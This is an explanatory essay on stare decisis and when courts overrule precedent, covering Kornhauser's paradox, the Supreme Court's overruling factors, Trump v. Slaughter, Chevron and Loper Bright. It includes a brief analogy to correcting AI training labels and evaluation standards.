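# When to overrule: stare decisis and the trade-off between stability and correcting errors, in courts and in AI evaluation

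## What stare decisis asks of a court

Stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided", is the practice by which courts follow their earlier decisions on the same legal question. It is strongest in common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, where judges' decisions make up much of the law. Courts in these systems follow some earlier decisions that they now think are wrong, but not all of them. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that judges should follow precedent unless it was "flatly absurd or unjust", according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Lawyers have argued ever since about how wide that exception is.

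### Precedent, holding, distinguishing, overruling

In an invented case, a shop sends a buyer a lamp. The courier leaves the parcel on her doorstep, a thief takes it, and the buyer sues the shop for a refund. The parties agree on the facts but disagree about who bears the loss in law when goods vanish after the courier has left them at the right door. No statute settles the question. The court rules for the shop, reasoning that a seller has done its part once the goods reach the address the buyer gave.

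That decision is now a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts treat as a reason, often a binding one, to decide the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that most lawsuits never produce a precedent, because the parties argue only about what happened. Later courts are bound by the holding, or *ratio decidendi*, which is the ruling on the disputed point of law together with the facts the ruling depended on. If the judge remarked in passing that a buyer who had paid for a signature on delivery might have had a stronger case, that remark is *obiter dictum*, and later courts are free to ignore it. Judges seldom state the holding in one sentence, so later courts have to work out how far it reaches. They might have to decide, for example, whether the doorstep rule covers a parcel left in the lobby of a block of flats.

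Two years later another buyer loses a parcel in the same way, but he had asked the shop in writing to hold the goods at a depot. The court can distinguish the precedent, which means leaving it in force but holding that it does not cover the present facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two formal limits: the new ruling must keep every fact in the old holding and add to them, and it must still support the result in the old case. The court would meet both limits by ruling that the buyer bears the loss unless he asked for the goods to go elsewhere.

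A third buyer wrote no such letter. Her case matches the lamp case, but the court now thinks that sellers, who choose the couriers, should bear the loss. If it has the power, it can overrule the precedent by declaring that the earlier decision is no longer law. Overruling normally applies to past events as well as future ones, so a shop that sent parcels last month relying on the old rule may owe refunds.

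In practice, the two moves can be hard to tell apart. In Connecticut Public's *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent* (2026), a radio interview, Adam Feldman of the blog Empirical SCOTUS gave the example of *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a 1970s decision that limited public funding for religious bodies. The US Supreme Court kept narrowing the decision until it no longer applied to any situation but, according to Feldman, never said the decision was overruled.

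### Vertical and horizontal

Vertical stare decisis is a lower court's duty to follow the courts above it, and horizontal stare decisis is a court's practice of following its own earlier decisions. Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote on the subject as a law professor and is now a Supreme Court justice, treats vertical stare decisis as a rule without exceptions. A court of appeals must apply a Supreme Court precedent that governs its case, even when other Supreme Court decisions have undercut the precedent's reasoning, and leave it to the Supreme Court to overrule. The lower court therefore doesn't weigh stability against correction. That trade-off arises in horizontal stare decisis, where the court that doubts a decision also has some power to undo it.

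The strength of stare decisis is how much reason a court needs to overrule a precedent, beyond believing it wrong. The US federal courts have not settled on a single strength, as Barrett (2013) describes in *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement*.

Horizontal stare decisis hardly exists in the district courts, which hold trials. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), reprinted by the legal research company Alexi, a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case.

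In the federal courts of appeals, stare decisis is close to absolute. Three-judge panels hear most cases, and no panel may overrule another. Only the Supreme Court or the court sitting *en banc*, with its judges assembled as a body, can do that. National Law Review's *Dare to Compare! 5th Circuit Reaffirms Comparator Requirement in Discrimination Cases* (2026) describes a recent example from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. Joe Martin Bravo, a Mexican-American teacher in Dallas, lost his job after students complained about his remarks in class, and he sued for discrimination. Circuit precedent required him to point to a comparable employee outside his group whom the school district had treated better. He had none, but argued that a 2025 Supreme Court decision, which warned against "inflexible formulations" of the test for discrimination, had undermined the requirement. The panel replied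 that it had to follow circuit precedent unless the Supreme Court "unequivocally" overruled it, and that the 2025 decision concerned a different issue. According to *Conflicts of Precedent*, some other circuits let a panel drop a circuit precedent once the Supreme Court has cast doubt on it, without waiting for the full court.

The Supreme Court treats its own precedents more flexibly. It describes stare decisis as a policy, not an "inexorable command", though it says it wants some special justification beyond disagreement before it overrules a precedent. On June 29, 2026, it voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Barrett reports that the Court is least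 willing to overrule its readings of statutes, more willing to overrule common law rulings, and most willing to overrule its readings of the Constitution. The Court's stated reason is that Congress can fix a misread statute by passing another one, while amending the Constitution is very difficult.

Judges created this arrangement themselves, and Barrett acknowledges that it could have been different. Its critics want to change it in opposite directions. Mead, in *Stare Decisis in the Inferior Courts of the United States*, argues that neither rank nor institutional character justifies district courts behaving so differently from courts of appeals, and he wants each district to bind itself as the circuits do. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit proposed that circuit panels stop binding one another, in a lecture summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Oldham Wants To Restore A Judiciary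 Without Horizontal Stare Decisis* (2025). He objects that the first panel to reach a question settles it permanently, however thin its reasoning and however badly the lawyers argued the case.

Oldham denies that disorder would follow, noting that circuits already leave more than 80% of their decisions unpublished and that the full Fifth Circuit sits only about a dozen times a year. The first figure supports him less than it seems to, because a panel that leaves a decision unpublished is usually applying published precedent to a routine case. The second is stronger evidence, because a nearly absolute rule is hard to defend if the body that can correct its errors hardly ever meets. In a reply, *Lawrence Bluestone Pens Op-Ed For Law360*, the commercial litigator Bluestone (2025) expects courts to become less predictable, look more partisan and cost litigants far more.

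### The puzzle

The obligation to follow a precedent that governs her case changes a judge's decision only if she thinks the precedent wrong, because otherwise she would reach the same result without it. It then requires her to give a decision that she would otherwise call a mistake. Kornhauser's *An Economic Perspective on Stare Decisis* (1989) treats this paradox as central to the subject. Justice Antonin Scalia, whom Barrett quotes, put it more bluntly: judges must say "that what is false under proper analysis must nonetheless be held to be true". Outside court, people who decide that last year's choice was a mistake usually feel free to choose differently this year, unless others have come to depend on it.

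The puzzle does not arise in every case. Sometimes the law leaves a question open, so that the first court could have decided either way without error, and a later court gives up nothing by following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that common law systems could have confined stare decisis to such decisions. Instead, they bind courts to erroneous decisions too, and give some courts a limited power to overrule. A busy court may also follow a precedent without checking whether it is right, because checking takes time, and in that case it never knowingly decides wrongly. The puzzle remains for a judge who has examined the precedent and disagrees with it.

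Kornhauser takes a "wrong" precedent to be one that would be wrong if the earlier decision did not exist. The word cannot mean wrong all things considered, because the precedent is itself one of the things to consider. A judge is therefore right to follow a wrong precedent if the reasons for standing by it outweigh the harm of the error. Kornhauser built formal models to find out whether such reasons exist and how strong they are, and thought them harder to supply than lawyers tend to assume.

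### How a decision can be wrong

Those reasons also vary with what is wrong with the precedent. Kornhauser imagines a judge, Henry, who has to decide who pays when a car injures a pedestrian. Under a negligence rule, the driver pays only if she was careless and the pedestrian was not. Under Kornhauser's version of strict liability, the driver pays unless the pedestrian was careless and she was not. Henry chooses negligence. Another judge, Liza, later hears the same kind of case and thinks negligence is the wrong rule.

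Henry may have been mistaken from the start, either because he misjudged the burden on drivers of taking care, and Liza has better information, or because he misread the authorities. Barrett's example of a misreading is *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), in which the Supreme Court reconsidered a 1981 rule that let police search the inside of a car whenever they had arrested someone who had just been in it. The majority thought that the 1981 Court had misapplied an older precedent, which allowed searches only of the area an arrested person could reach. Both sides were arguing over the same standard. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because of stare decisis. He would have looked for a better rule had the question been new, but he did not think the old one had done enough harm to justify overruling it.

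Henry may also have been right at the time, and circumstances may have changed since. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so they drive more than they would if they had to pay. That is tolerable while driving is worth far more to people than walking. If walking gains enough in value, strict liability becomes the better rule, and Liza would be wrong to follow Henry's decision even though it was correct when he made it. The same problem could arise if Henry were still the judge.

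Liza and Henry may also agree on every fact but want different things from the law. Barrett argues that many of the best-known constitutional overrulings stem from this kind of disagreement. *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) struck down a law against sex between men or between women and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). The majority said that *Bowers* had the history wrong, a charge of plain error. It also said that present attitudes mattered more than old traditions anyway, which is a different view of how to read the Constitution. Barrett calls "error" in such cases "a stand-in for jurisprudential disagreement". More evidence will not resolve that disagreement, and the precedents considered erroneous change when the majority does.

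Disagreement over values can support opposite conclusions about stare decisis. Barrett thinks it is a reason to keep the presumption in favor of precedent weak in constitutional cases, since justices will not give up their deepest commitments. She would still keep some presumption, so that a new majority has to explain itself and be sure enough to justify the disruption. Kornhauser thinks such disagreement provides one of the better arguments for binding a court to precedent when it sits in panels, because otherwise the result depends on which judge a litigant draws. *Stare Decisis and Judicial Log-Rolls* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2015) adds that judges with different values can all do better under a shared compromise rule than by taking turns imposing their own, though each has a short-term temptation to defect.

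Kornhauser also lists ordinary fallibility as a source of error. Judges who know they often get the details of individual cases wrong may do better with a simple rule that works on average. But this gives Liza a reason to follow Henry only if he was trying to write a good rule for the whole class of cases. If he was trying to do justice between one driver and one pedestrian, she has no reason to think his answer suits her case.

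### What there is to weigh

Whatever the kind of error, a court considering whether to overrule has three quantities to weigh. Accumulated error is the harm a wrong rule does while it stands, including through later decisions built on it. If the doorstep rule is wrong, the harm falls on every buyer who pays for a stolen lamp, and also on tenants once a court extends the rule to lobbies. Reliance cost is the loss that changing a rule causes to those who acted on it, such as shops that set their prices without insuring parcels. It is usually the largest part of the switching cost, the one-time cost of replacing a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court was already reluctant in the early 1800s to overrule decisions on property and contract because people had relied on them.

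Kornhauser distinguishes predictability, how well people can foresee what a court will decide, from sameness. A rule that changes on a date everyone knows is perfectly predictable, while a litigant before a court whose judges disagree may be unable to foresee the outcome even though nothing in the world has changed. Predictability also depends on a court's overall habits, so one overruling can change how people read decisions that the court left alone.

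AI developers face a similar choice about their own past judgments, though this analogy is the report's and not the legal writers'. A label is the recorded judgment or correct answer attached to an example used for training or testing, such as a radiologist's note that a scan shows a fracture. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. For example, people might pick the better of two answers many thousands of times; the reward model learns to predict their picks, and the second model learns to write answers that score well. An evaluation standard is the set of tasks, scoring rules and thresholds by which developers and outsiders judge an AI system. Later work takes all three as given, much as later courts take a holding, but any of them can be wrong or out of date. The radiologist may have misread the scan, the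 right answer to a tax question may have changed with the law, or a new team may care less about politeness and more about accuracy than the old one did. Developers who correct such a fault can no longer compare this year's scores directly with last year's and may have to repeat work that depended on the old version, but if they leave it in place, it affects every model trained or ranked with it.

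## The tests courts use before they overrule

The US Supreme Court has never said how strong the "special justification" for overruling a precedent must be, and sometimes it asks only for "strong grounds". To decide whether such grounds exist, it considers several factors. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) these were the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its consistency with related decisions, the workability of its rule, developments since the decision, and reliance on it. The list is open-ended, and the Court does not explain how much each factor counts. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the Court's use of these factors in constitutional cases and found it difficult to predict when the Court would overrule a precedent.

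### Five factors and their evidence

A court judges the quality of a precedent's reasoning by rereading the opinion and checking the authorities it relied on. *Janus* overruled *Abood* (1977), which had let government employers charge employees outside the union a share of its bargaining costs. The *Janus* majority objected that *Abood* justified fees imposed by the government by relying on cases in which the government had only permitted such fees at private employers. In *Barnette* (1943), the Court refuted, point by point, a three-year-old decision that had let schools compel pupils to salute the flag. This factor is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary disagreement, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that it is enough by itself to justify overruling.

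To test consistency, courts compare the precedent with the rest of the case law. Later decisions may have undermined its basis, or it may have been an outlier from the start. The Court gave the second reason in *Adarand* (1995), when it overruled a five-year-old decision that had reviewed federal racial preferences less strictly than state ones. It said it was restoring the law, not departing from it. Judges can disagree about which line of cases is the main one. In *Lawrence*, Justice Anthony Kennedy thought *Bowers* conflicted with two decisions from the 1990s, and Justice Scalia replied that those two were the outliers.

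A rule is unworkable if lower courts can't apply it consistently, so a court considering whether to overrule looks at how judges have applied it. In 1976 the Supreme Court exempted the states from federal wage law in "areas of traditional government functions". Nine years later, in a case about transit workers in San Antonio, it abandoned the test because judges had never found a reliable way to tell a traditional function from a new one. People who disagree about the merits of a precedent can still check how consistently judges have applied it, which makes workability one of the more useful factors.

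Evidence of changed facts comes from outside the law. Until 2018, a state could make a retailer collect sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Court overruled the two decisions that had established this rule, citing the growth of internet shopping and estimates that states were losing up to $33 billion a year. This resembles Kornhauser's example of a liability rule that changed circumstances had made outdated. Sometimes only people's understanding of the facts has changed. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court cited psychological research on the harm segregation did to black children and rejected any contrary assumption in its 1896 decision upholding segregation.

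Unlike the other four, reliance is a reason to keep a precedent even if it is flawed. Courts look at what people did because of the rule, such as signing contracts, passing statutes or building routines. Unions and public employers had negotiated contracts with *Abood* in mind. The *Janus* majority answered that the contracts would expire within a few years, that *Abood*'s line between permitted and forbidden fees was too vague to rely on, and that the Court's own criticism of *Abood* had put everyone on notice. The last answer lets a court weaken the case for reliance by criticizing a precedent for long enough. Reliance does sometimes prevail, as in 2000, when the Court kept the *Miranda* warnings, which police give suspects before questioning, despite doubts about the reasoning behind them, because they had "become embedded in routine police practice".

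### Who else can fix the mistake

The usual authority for holding statutory precedents more firmly than constitutional ones is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas* (1932), a tax case in which the majority followed a precedent he thought wrong. Brandeis accepted that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it right, because the legislature can fix a bad rule. In constitutional cases, he wrote, "correction through legislative action is practically impossible", so the Court has to correct itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, constitutional amendments have overturned only five Supreme Court precedents in the country's history.

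*Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) shows how much it can matter that a precedent interprets a statute. Stephen Kimble had sold Marvel a patent on a toy for shooting foam string like Spider-Man, in return for a 3% royalty with no end date. A 1964 precedent, *Brulotte*, made royalties unenforceable once a patent had expired. Kimble argued that *Brulotte* rested on bad economics. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, largely conceded the point but refused to overrule the case. *Brulotte* interpreted the patent statute, Congress had revised that statute several times without touching the rule, and bills to change it had failed. In those circumstances, she wrote, the Court would need a "superspecial justification" to overrule. She said antitrust law is different because Congress wrote the main antitrust statute in broad terms and left judges to develop it.

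The Supreme Court is more reluctant to overrule its readings of statutes than its readings of the Constitution, because Congress can correct a mistaken reading of a statute by amending it. But Congress may leave a mistaken reading alone because it is busy or deadlocked, not because it approves, and its power to correct the Court then has little practical effect. The distinction still makes sense as a matter of degree, because amending the Constitution is harder than amending a statute.

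If Brandeis was right, the highest court in the United Kingdom ought to hold its precedents more firmly than the US Supreme Court does, because Parliament can reverse any of its decisions with an ordinary Act. For a long time the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, treated its precedents as absolutely binding. In *London Tramways v. London County Council* (1898), a tramway company asked it to reconsider a question it had recently decided. Lord Halsbury replied that the House was bound by its own decisions on points of law, which left only Parliament able to correct its mistakes. He admitted that this might cause hardship in some cases, but thought the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting litigants reargue every question would be far worse.

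The House ended this arrangement without waiting for a case. On 26 July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, read out a Practice Statement on behalf of himself and his fellow judges. They would treat their earlier decisions as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". Lower courts would still be bound by the House's decisions. The statement contains no test for deciding when a precedent is wrong, but it lists reasons for caution: the danger of upsetting, after the fact, contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

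The judges have used the power sparingly. In *Jones* (1972), several of the seven judges thought an earlier decision on industrial injury benefits was wrong, but the House left it in place. A year later, in *Knuller*, Lord Reid still thought the House had been wrong to recognise a crime of conspiracy to corrupt public morals in a 1961 decision from which he had dissented, but he voted to leave the matter to Parliament. The House was readier to overrule when a rule had become outdated. In *Herrington* (1972), it abandoned a 1929 decision under which landowners owed child trespassers almost no duty of care. It was also readier to overrule when people had had little time to rely on the error. In *Shivpuri* (1986), it overruled a decision on criminal attempts that was barely a year old, and Lord Bridge, who had helped make that decision, wrote the leading opinion against it. The UK Supreme Court,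 which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, has kept the Practice Statement.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The American factors are easier to assess in a single case. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, without claiming any of these grounds. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court held that he had no right to fire Humphrey. Nine years earlier, in *Myers*, the Court had said that the President could dismiss a postmaster at will. *Humphrey's Executor* distinguished *Myers* by reasoning that the commission did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work, such as investigating for Congress and advising courts on remedies,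 so its members held no executive power.

President Donald Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, citing a mismatch with his administration's priorities and no misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order. Both courts had little choice, since a binding precedent covered her agency. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, argued mainly from the Constitution's text and early history that the President alone holds all the executive power and must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He then spent about four pages on stare decisis and wrote that every relevant factor favored overruling. He named four factors and did not include changed facts.

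On quality of reasoning, Roberts called *Humphrey's Executor* "a result in search of a rationale". In his view, investigating and prosecuting companies could only be executive work. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who had written in 1952 that "quasi" was "a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion".

On consistency, Roberts wrote that the Court had applied the precedent only once, in 1958, to a commission that handled claims from wartime prisoners and internees. Since then it had conceded, in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), that the commission's powers would now count as at least partly executive, and had refused in 2010 and 2020 to extend the precedent to new kinds of agency. He argued that keeping the precedent would mean departing from nearly everything the Court had since decided on the subject.

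On workability, he listed five competing accounts of which agencies the precedent protected: all those led by several members, only those balanced between the parties, those with a little executive power, those without the President's exclusive powers, or only those just like the commission of 1935.

Roberts spent longest on reliance. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it set up agencies insulated from the President. "That is precisely the problem", he replied. In his view, such agencies come under the influence of Congress rather than escaping politics. Congress may well have relied on the precedent to take more power for itself, but he did not count this as a "legitimate" reliance interest. No branch of government, he said, can gain power by adverse possession, the rule that lets someone who occupies another person's land for long enough come to own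 it. He added that ordinary citizens rely most on the Constitution's protection of their liberty, borrowing a line from a 2020 opinion joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in this case.

Sotomayor argued that the majority should have kept *Humphrey's Executor* even if it was wrong, which she did not think it was, because stare decisis has no purpose unless courts stick to some wrong decisions. She began with reliance, which she said counts for more when a legislature has acted on a precedent. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House of Representatives amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to write the ruling into it. Senators considering job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, were advised to wait for the decision, and Congress then kept the protection. Over the following decades it set up dozens more agencies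 on the same model. Their other safeguards also depend on job protection, because a President who can fire commissioners at will can get around a rule requiring seats for both parties by firing one party's members.

She then argued that this reliance was legitimate. The Court had told Congress in 1935 that it could create such agencies, and Congress relied on that. If the reliance was improper only because *Humphrey's Executor* was wrong, she wrote, the majority "gets stare decisis backwards". The objection is strong. Unless the precedent was wrong, Congress held no power that belonged to the President, so the adverse possession argument assumes the error and then uses it to dismiss the main reason for tolerating error. The law professor Michael Dorf makes a similar point about the public's reliance on its liberties in Dorf on Law's *One Grudging Cheer and Multiple Emphatic Jeers for Trump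 v. Slaughter*. He argues that there will always be a reliance interest in whatever the Court thinks the Constitution requires, and if that outweighs concrete reliance, reliance can never save a constitutional precedent.

Dorf also considers a better argument for the majority, based on *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, even though Congress had written it into nearly 300 statutes. But *Chadha* overruled no precedent. The Court had never approved the legislative veto, so the case offers little evidence about what happens when the Court withdraws approval it has given.

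Sotomayor is less convincing on private reliance. She wrote that companies and ordinary Americans had arranged their affairs expecting expertise to guide some government decisions, but she offered little evidence of what any of them had done differently. She mostly cited another justice's remarks about the economic damage that doubt over the Federal Reserve's independence could cause.

The dissent had the better evidence on workability. Sotomayor said there were few later cases because there were few disputes. Congress kept creating such agencies, more than a dozen Presidents went along, and hardly anyone sued. She blamed the recent confusion in the lower courts on the Supreme Court's emergency orders of 2025, which had let the President remove officials while the precedent still stood. The majority's own examples support her on the timing. Of the five competing readings it listed, four come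 from opinions written in 2024 and 2025, and the fifth comes from Slaughter's brief. Peter Shane, a law professor, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris*. He argues that the Court itself caused the unpredictability by cutting the precedent back since 2010.

A court also has to ask whether the new rule would be more workable than the old one. Sotomayor listed questions that overruling *Humphrey's Executor* would reopen, such as whether the President can now fire Tax Court judges or career civil servants. The majority left the question about the judges for another case. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Sotomayor asked how closely another agency would have to resemble the Fed to qualify for the same protection.

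The argument over consistency is more evenly balanced. Roberts cited *Morrison* as a retreat from *Humphrey's Executor*, but Dorf points out that the Court loosened the "quasi" categories in *Morrison* to protect a prosecutor whose work was plainly executive, which extended the logic of *Humphrey's Executor*. Still, the Congressional Research Service agrees with Roberts that the later decisions undercut the precedent's rationale while formally leaving it in place. Anyone who had read those decisions had reason to doubt that the precedent would last.

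Congress may also find it harder to correct the Court after *Slaughter*. It can still abolish these agencies or take back their powers, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that the President would probably veto such a bill, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Legislation is usually the easier way to correct a ruling, but here the President, who gains from the ruling, can veto the correction.

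### The campaign-finance case

A day later, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the same six justices overruled another precedent and struck down the federal cap on what a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The cap was meant to stop donors from getting around the limits on contributions to candidates by sending the money through the party. By 2026 it ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The Court had upheld the cap by five votes to four in *Colorado II* (2001).

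Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion used a different list from the one Roberts had used the day before. He considered how egregious the error was, how the precedent had affected the law and the world, and whether anyone had a reliance interest that deserved weight. To show the error, he drew heavily on Justice Clarence Thomas's 2001 dissent, then argued that later decisions had vindicated it by requiring a closer fit between a spending limit and its purpose. Among the effects, he included a changed fact, the parties' loss of ground to outside groups. In the 2024 election cycle, political action committees raised over $15.7 billion, while the parties raised $2.7 billion. Outside groups might have relied on *Colorado II*, but he dismissed their interest as an "unwarranted and unfair advantage" over the parties.

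Kagan, in dissent, wrote that the Court "used to insist" on a special justification but now mostly explained why it would have decided the old case differently. She thought the changed facts weighed against overruling. The Court's own rulings had created the big outside groups, and in 2014 it had also struck down the $123,200 cap on a donor's total giving over two years. Since then a donor could give about $550,000 to a joint fundraising committee, and most of that money could go toward the campaign of a candidate who could accept only $7,000 from the donor directly. If the limits on coordinated spending existed to block that route, the need for them had grown. Both sides had accurate figures, but they disagreed about which change mattered because one side worried more about weak parties and the other about corruption.

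### Whether the factors decide anything

In *Settled Versus Right* (2017), Randy Kozel explains disputes like these by arguing that a judge's theory of how to read the Constitution largely determines how that judge assesses the factors. A judge who thinks courts must enforce the text's original meaning will regard a departure from it as a serious and continuing harm, however well the rule works, while one who gives more weight to practice and consequences may see no harm at all. The two can apply the same factors in good faith and reach opposite results, so stare decisis restrains judges least in the cases where they disagree most. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion.

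*Slaughter* fits this account fairly well. Roberts thought independent agencies had held misplaced power for ninety years, while Sotomayor saw a settled arrangement that Congress and many Presidents had accepted. But judges sometimes keep precedents that are wrong under their own theory. Scalia doubted that the Constitution's original meaning justified applying most of the Bill of Rights to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, he accepted the practice anyway in a 2010 gun case because it was "both long established and narrowly limited". He put stability above his theory, but no rule required that choice or specified which precedents to keep.

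Kozel wants to reduce the influence of theory by excluding questions that judges can answer only by consulting their theories, such as how harmful a precedent's results are. That would leave questions that judges with different theories can discuss on common ground, such as whether lower courts can apply the rule and how much disruption a change would cause. *Slaughter* would then have been a harder case for the majority, since the dissent had the stronger arguments on workability and reliance. One objection is that some precedents should be overruled because of the harm they do. The rule that segregation was constitutional was easy to apply, and many states had built their school systems around it.

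In *Stare Decisis and Demonstrably Erroneous Precedents* (2001), Caleb Nelson starts by asking whether the precedent was demonstrably wrong, drawing on a distinction made by early American judges. Legal texts are often vague enough to allow several readings. If an earlier court chose one of the permissible readings, later courts should follow it even if they would have chosen another. If it chose a reading that the text rules out, they should normally overrule it without looking for a special justification, though Nelson allows exceptions where people have relied heavily on the mistake. This would remove much of Kornhauser's puzzle, because a judge would seldom have to follow a decision she could show to be wrong.

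Nelson argues that overruling demonstrably erroneous precedents would unsettle the law less than most lawyers expect. Judges need precedent when the text is open, because they might otherwise keep switching between readings. But when the text gives a definite answer, different judges should reach it independently, so overruling the mistake would move the law to a position where it is likely to stay. Thomas adopted a version of the test in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), writing of a demonstrably erroneous precedent, "We should not follow it."

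Nelson's argument depends on judges agreeing about which errors are demonstrable. Roberts wrote that *Slaughter* was "not a close case", but three of his colleagues found nothing in the Constitution's text or history to show that *Humphrey's Executor* was wrong, and nine justices had agreed with them in 1935. If each side thinks the other's error is plain, the test would not stop a new majority from overruling *Slaughter*. Nelson's supporters could define "demonstrable" more strictly, so that an error counts only if judges with different theories would all have to concede it. Few disputed precedents would then qualify, and *Humphrey's Executor* almost certainly would not.

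Even an error that everyone admits may not be worth correcting. By the time Kimble reached the Supreme Court, few economists defended the rule against royalties on expired patents, but the rule was fifty years old and companies knew how to write contracts that avoided it, for instance by spreading payments for use during the patent's lifetime over a longer period.

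## How a wrong precedent spreads, and how often one is overruled

The rule that Kimble attacked did limited harm, but other errors spread to later cases. Suppose the doorstep rule from the lamp case is wrong. At first it costs some buyers a refund. Then a tenant loses a parcel left in her lobby, and the court, taking the doorstep rule as given, asks only whether a lobby is like a doorstep. Another court relies on the lobby decision to decide who pays when someone breaks into a parcel locker. Sooner or later the rule produces a result that a judge can't accept, such as a loss for a buyer the shop knew was in the hospital, so the judge adds an exception. After several exceptions, a shop owner has to read all the cases to find out who bears the loss. A court that now wants to overrule the first decision also has to consider what will happen to the later ones that rely on it.

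### Forty years of *Chevron*

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) went through these stages on a much larger scale. The case concerned whether an Environmental Protection Agency regulation fitted the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The U.S. Supreme Court, with only six justices taking part, set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency in charge, even if it would have read the statute differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three, recounts what followed.

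The justices did not at first treat *Chevron* as a landmark, but federal courts soon used it routinely. By 2024 the Supreme Court had relied on it to uphold agencies' readings at least 70 times, and federal courts had cited it in more than 18,000 decisions. The Court extended *Chevron* in *Brand X* (2005), holding that an agency could adopt its own reading of an ambiguous statute even after a court had read the statute another way, so deference to agencies also weakened ordinary judicial precedents.

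Meanwhile the Court kept adding exceptions. Courts were to defer only if Congress had given the agency power to make binding rules and the agency had used that power. They were not to defer if the agency had followed the wrong procedure, if the statute belonged to another agency, or if the question had great economic and political significance. The Court was inconsistent about whether to defer on criminal statutes. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority in *Loper Bright*, said the exceptions had turned the test's two steps into "a dizzying breakdance". Some lower courts avoided the test by saying it made no difference to their case. The Supreme Court last deferred under *Chevron* in 2016.

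Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought most of the exceptions to *Chevron* were easy to apply and sensible, since they covered situations in which Congress probably had not wanted the agency to decide. In 99 cases out of 100, she wrote, everyone would agree about whether an agency administered a statute. She conceded that judges disagreed about the exception for major questions, but said it affected very few agency decisions. She also cited a study in which judges agreed with one another more often when they used *Chevron* than when they interpreted the statute from scratch. Roberts found this unsurprising, because *Chevron*'s second step favored the agency. He thought the study did not show whether judges could agree on what counted as ambiguous.

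A long list of exceptions is therefore weak evidence that a rule is wrong. Some exceptions carry out the rule's purpose, and others only protect people from its results. A rule's complexity also has to be compared with that of its replacement, as Kagan pointed out. Judges must now decide how much "respect" an agency's view deserves and how much discretion each statute gives the agency, and they may disagree about those questions just as often.

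### When the premise falls

Roberts based the overruling on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" when they review an agency's action. If that was right, thousands of decisions had rested on a mistaken premise, but he wrote that the Court was not calling them into question. Holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the one in *Chevron* itself, would keep the protection that statutory precedents receive, even though the Court had rejected the reasoning behind them. Proof that a decision had relied on *Chevron* would show at best that it was wrong, and error alone does not justify overruling a reading of a statute.

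Kagan welcomed this assurance but doubted its worth. She argued that many people had relied on agency rules that nobody had challenged in court, so no earlier holding protected them. And a court that wanted to discard an old decision could always find some special justification, as she thought the majority had just done. It is also unclear what the protected decisions settle, because a court that upheld an agency's reading as permissible never had to say it was the best one. A later court could treat such a decision as fixing the statute's meaning, or as approving only one regulation.

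Nearly two years later, *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) still listed which precedents are protected among the questions that *Loper Bright* had left open. Mulvey had been one of the lawyers on the winning side. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, describes two cases affected by the change. In the first, the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld an energy regulator's reading of a statute as "reasonable" under *Chevron*. When the case returned in September 2025, the court upheld the same reading as the best one. In the second, *Lopez*, a panel kept a precedent based on *Chevron*. Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing that the precedent was irreconcilable with *Loper Bright* and, in the foundation's account, that the panel had revived *Chevron* under another name.

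Boeglin (2026), in *Old Rulings, New Reasons*, calls it "reharmonizing" when a court keeps an old result but supplies a new legal basis for it, as the Washington court did. He proposes that courts do so when three conditions hold:

1. The precedent's original reasoning is no longer tenable.
2. There is a plausible alternative legal basis for the result.
3. The benefits of keeping the result outweigh the cost to the integrity of legal doctrine.

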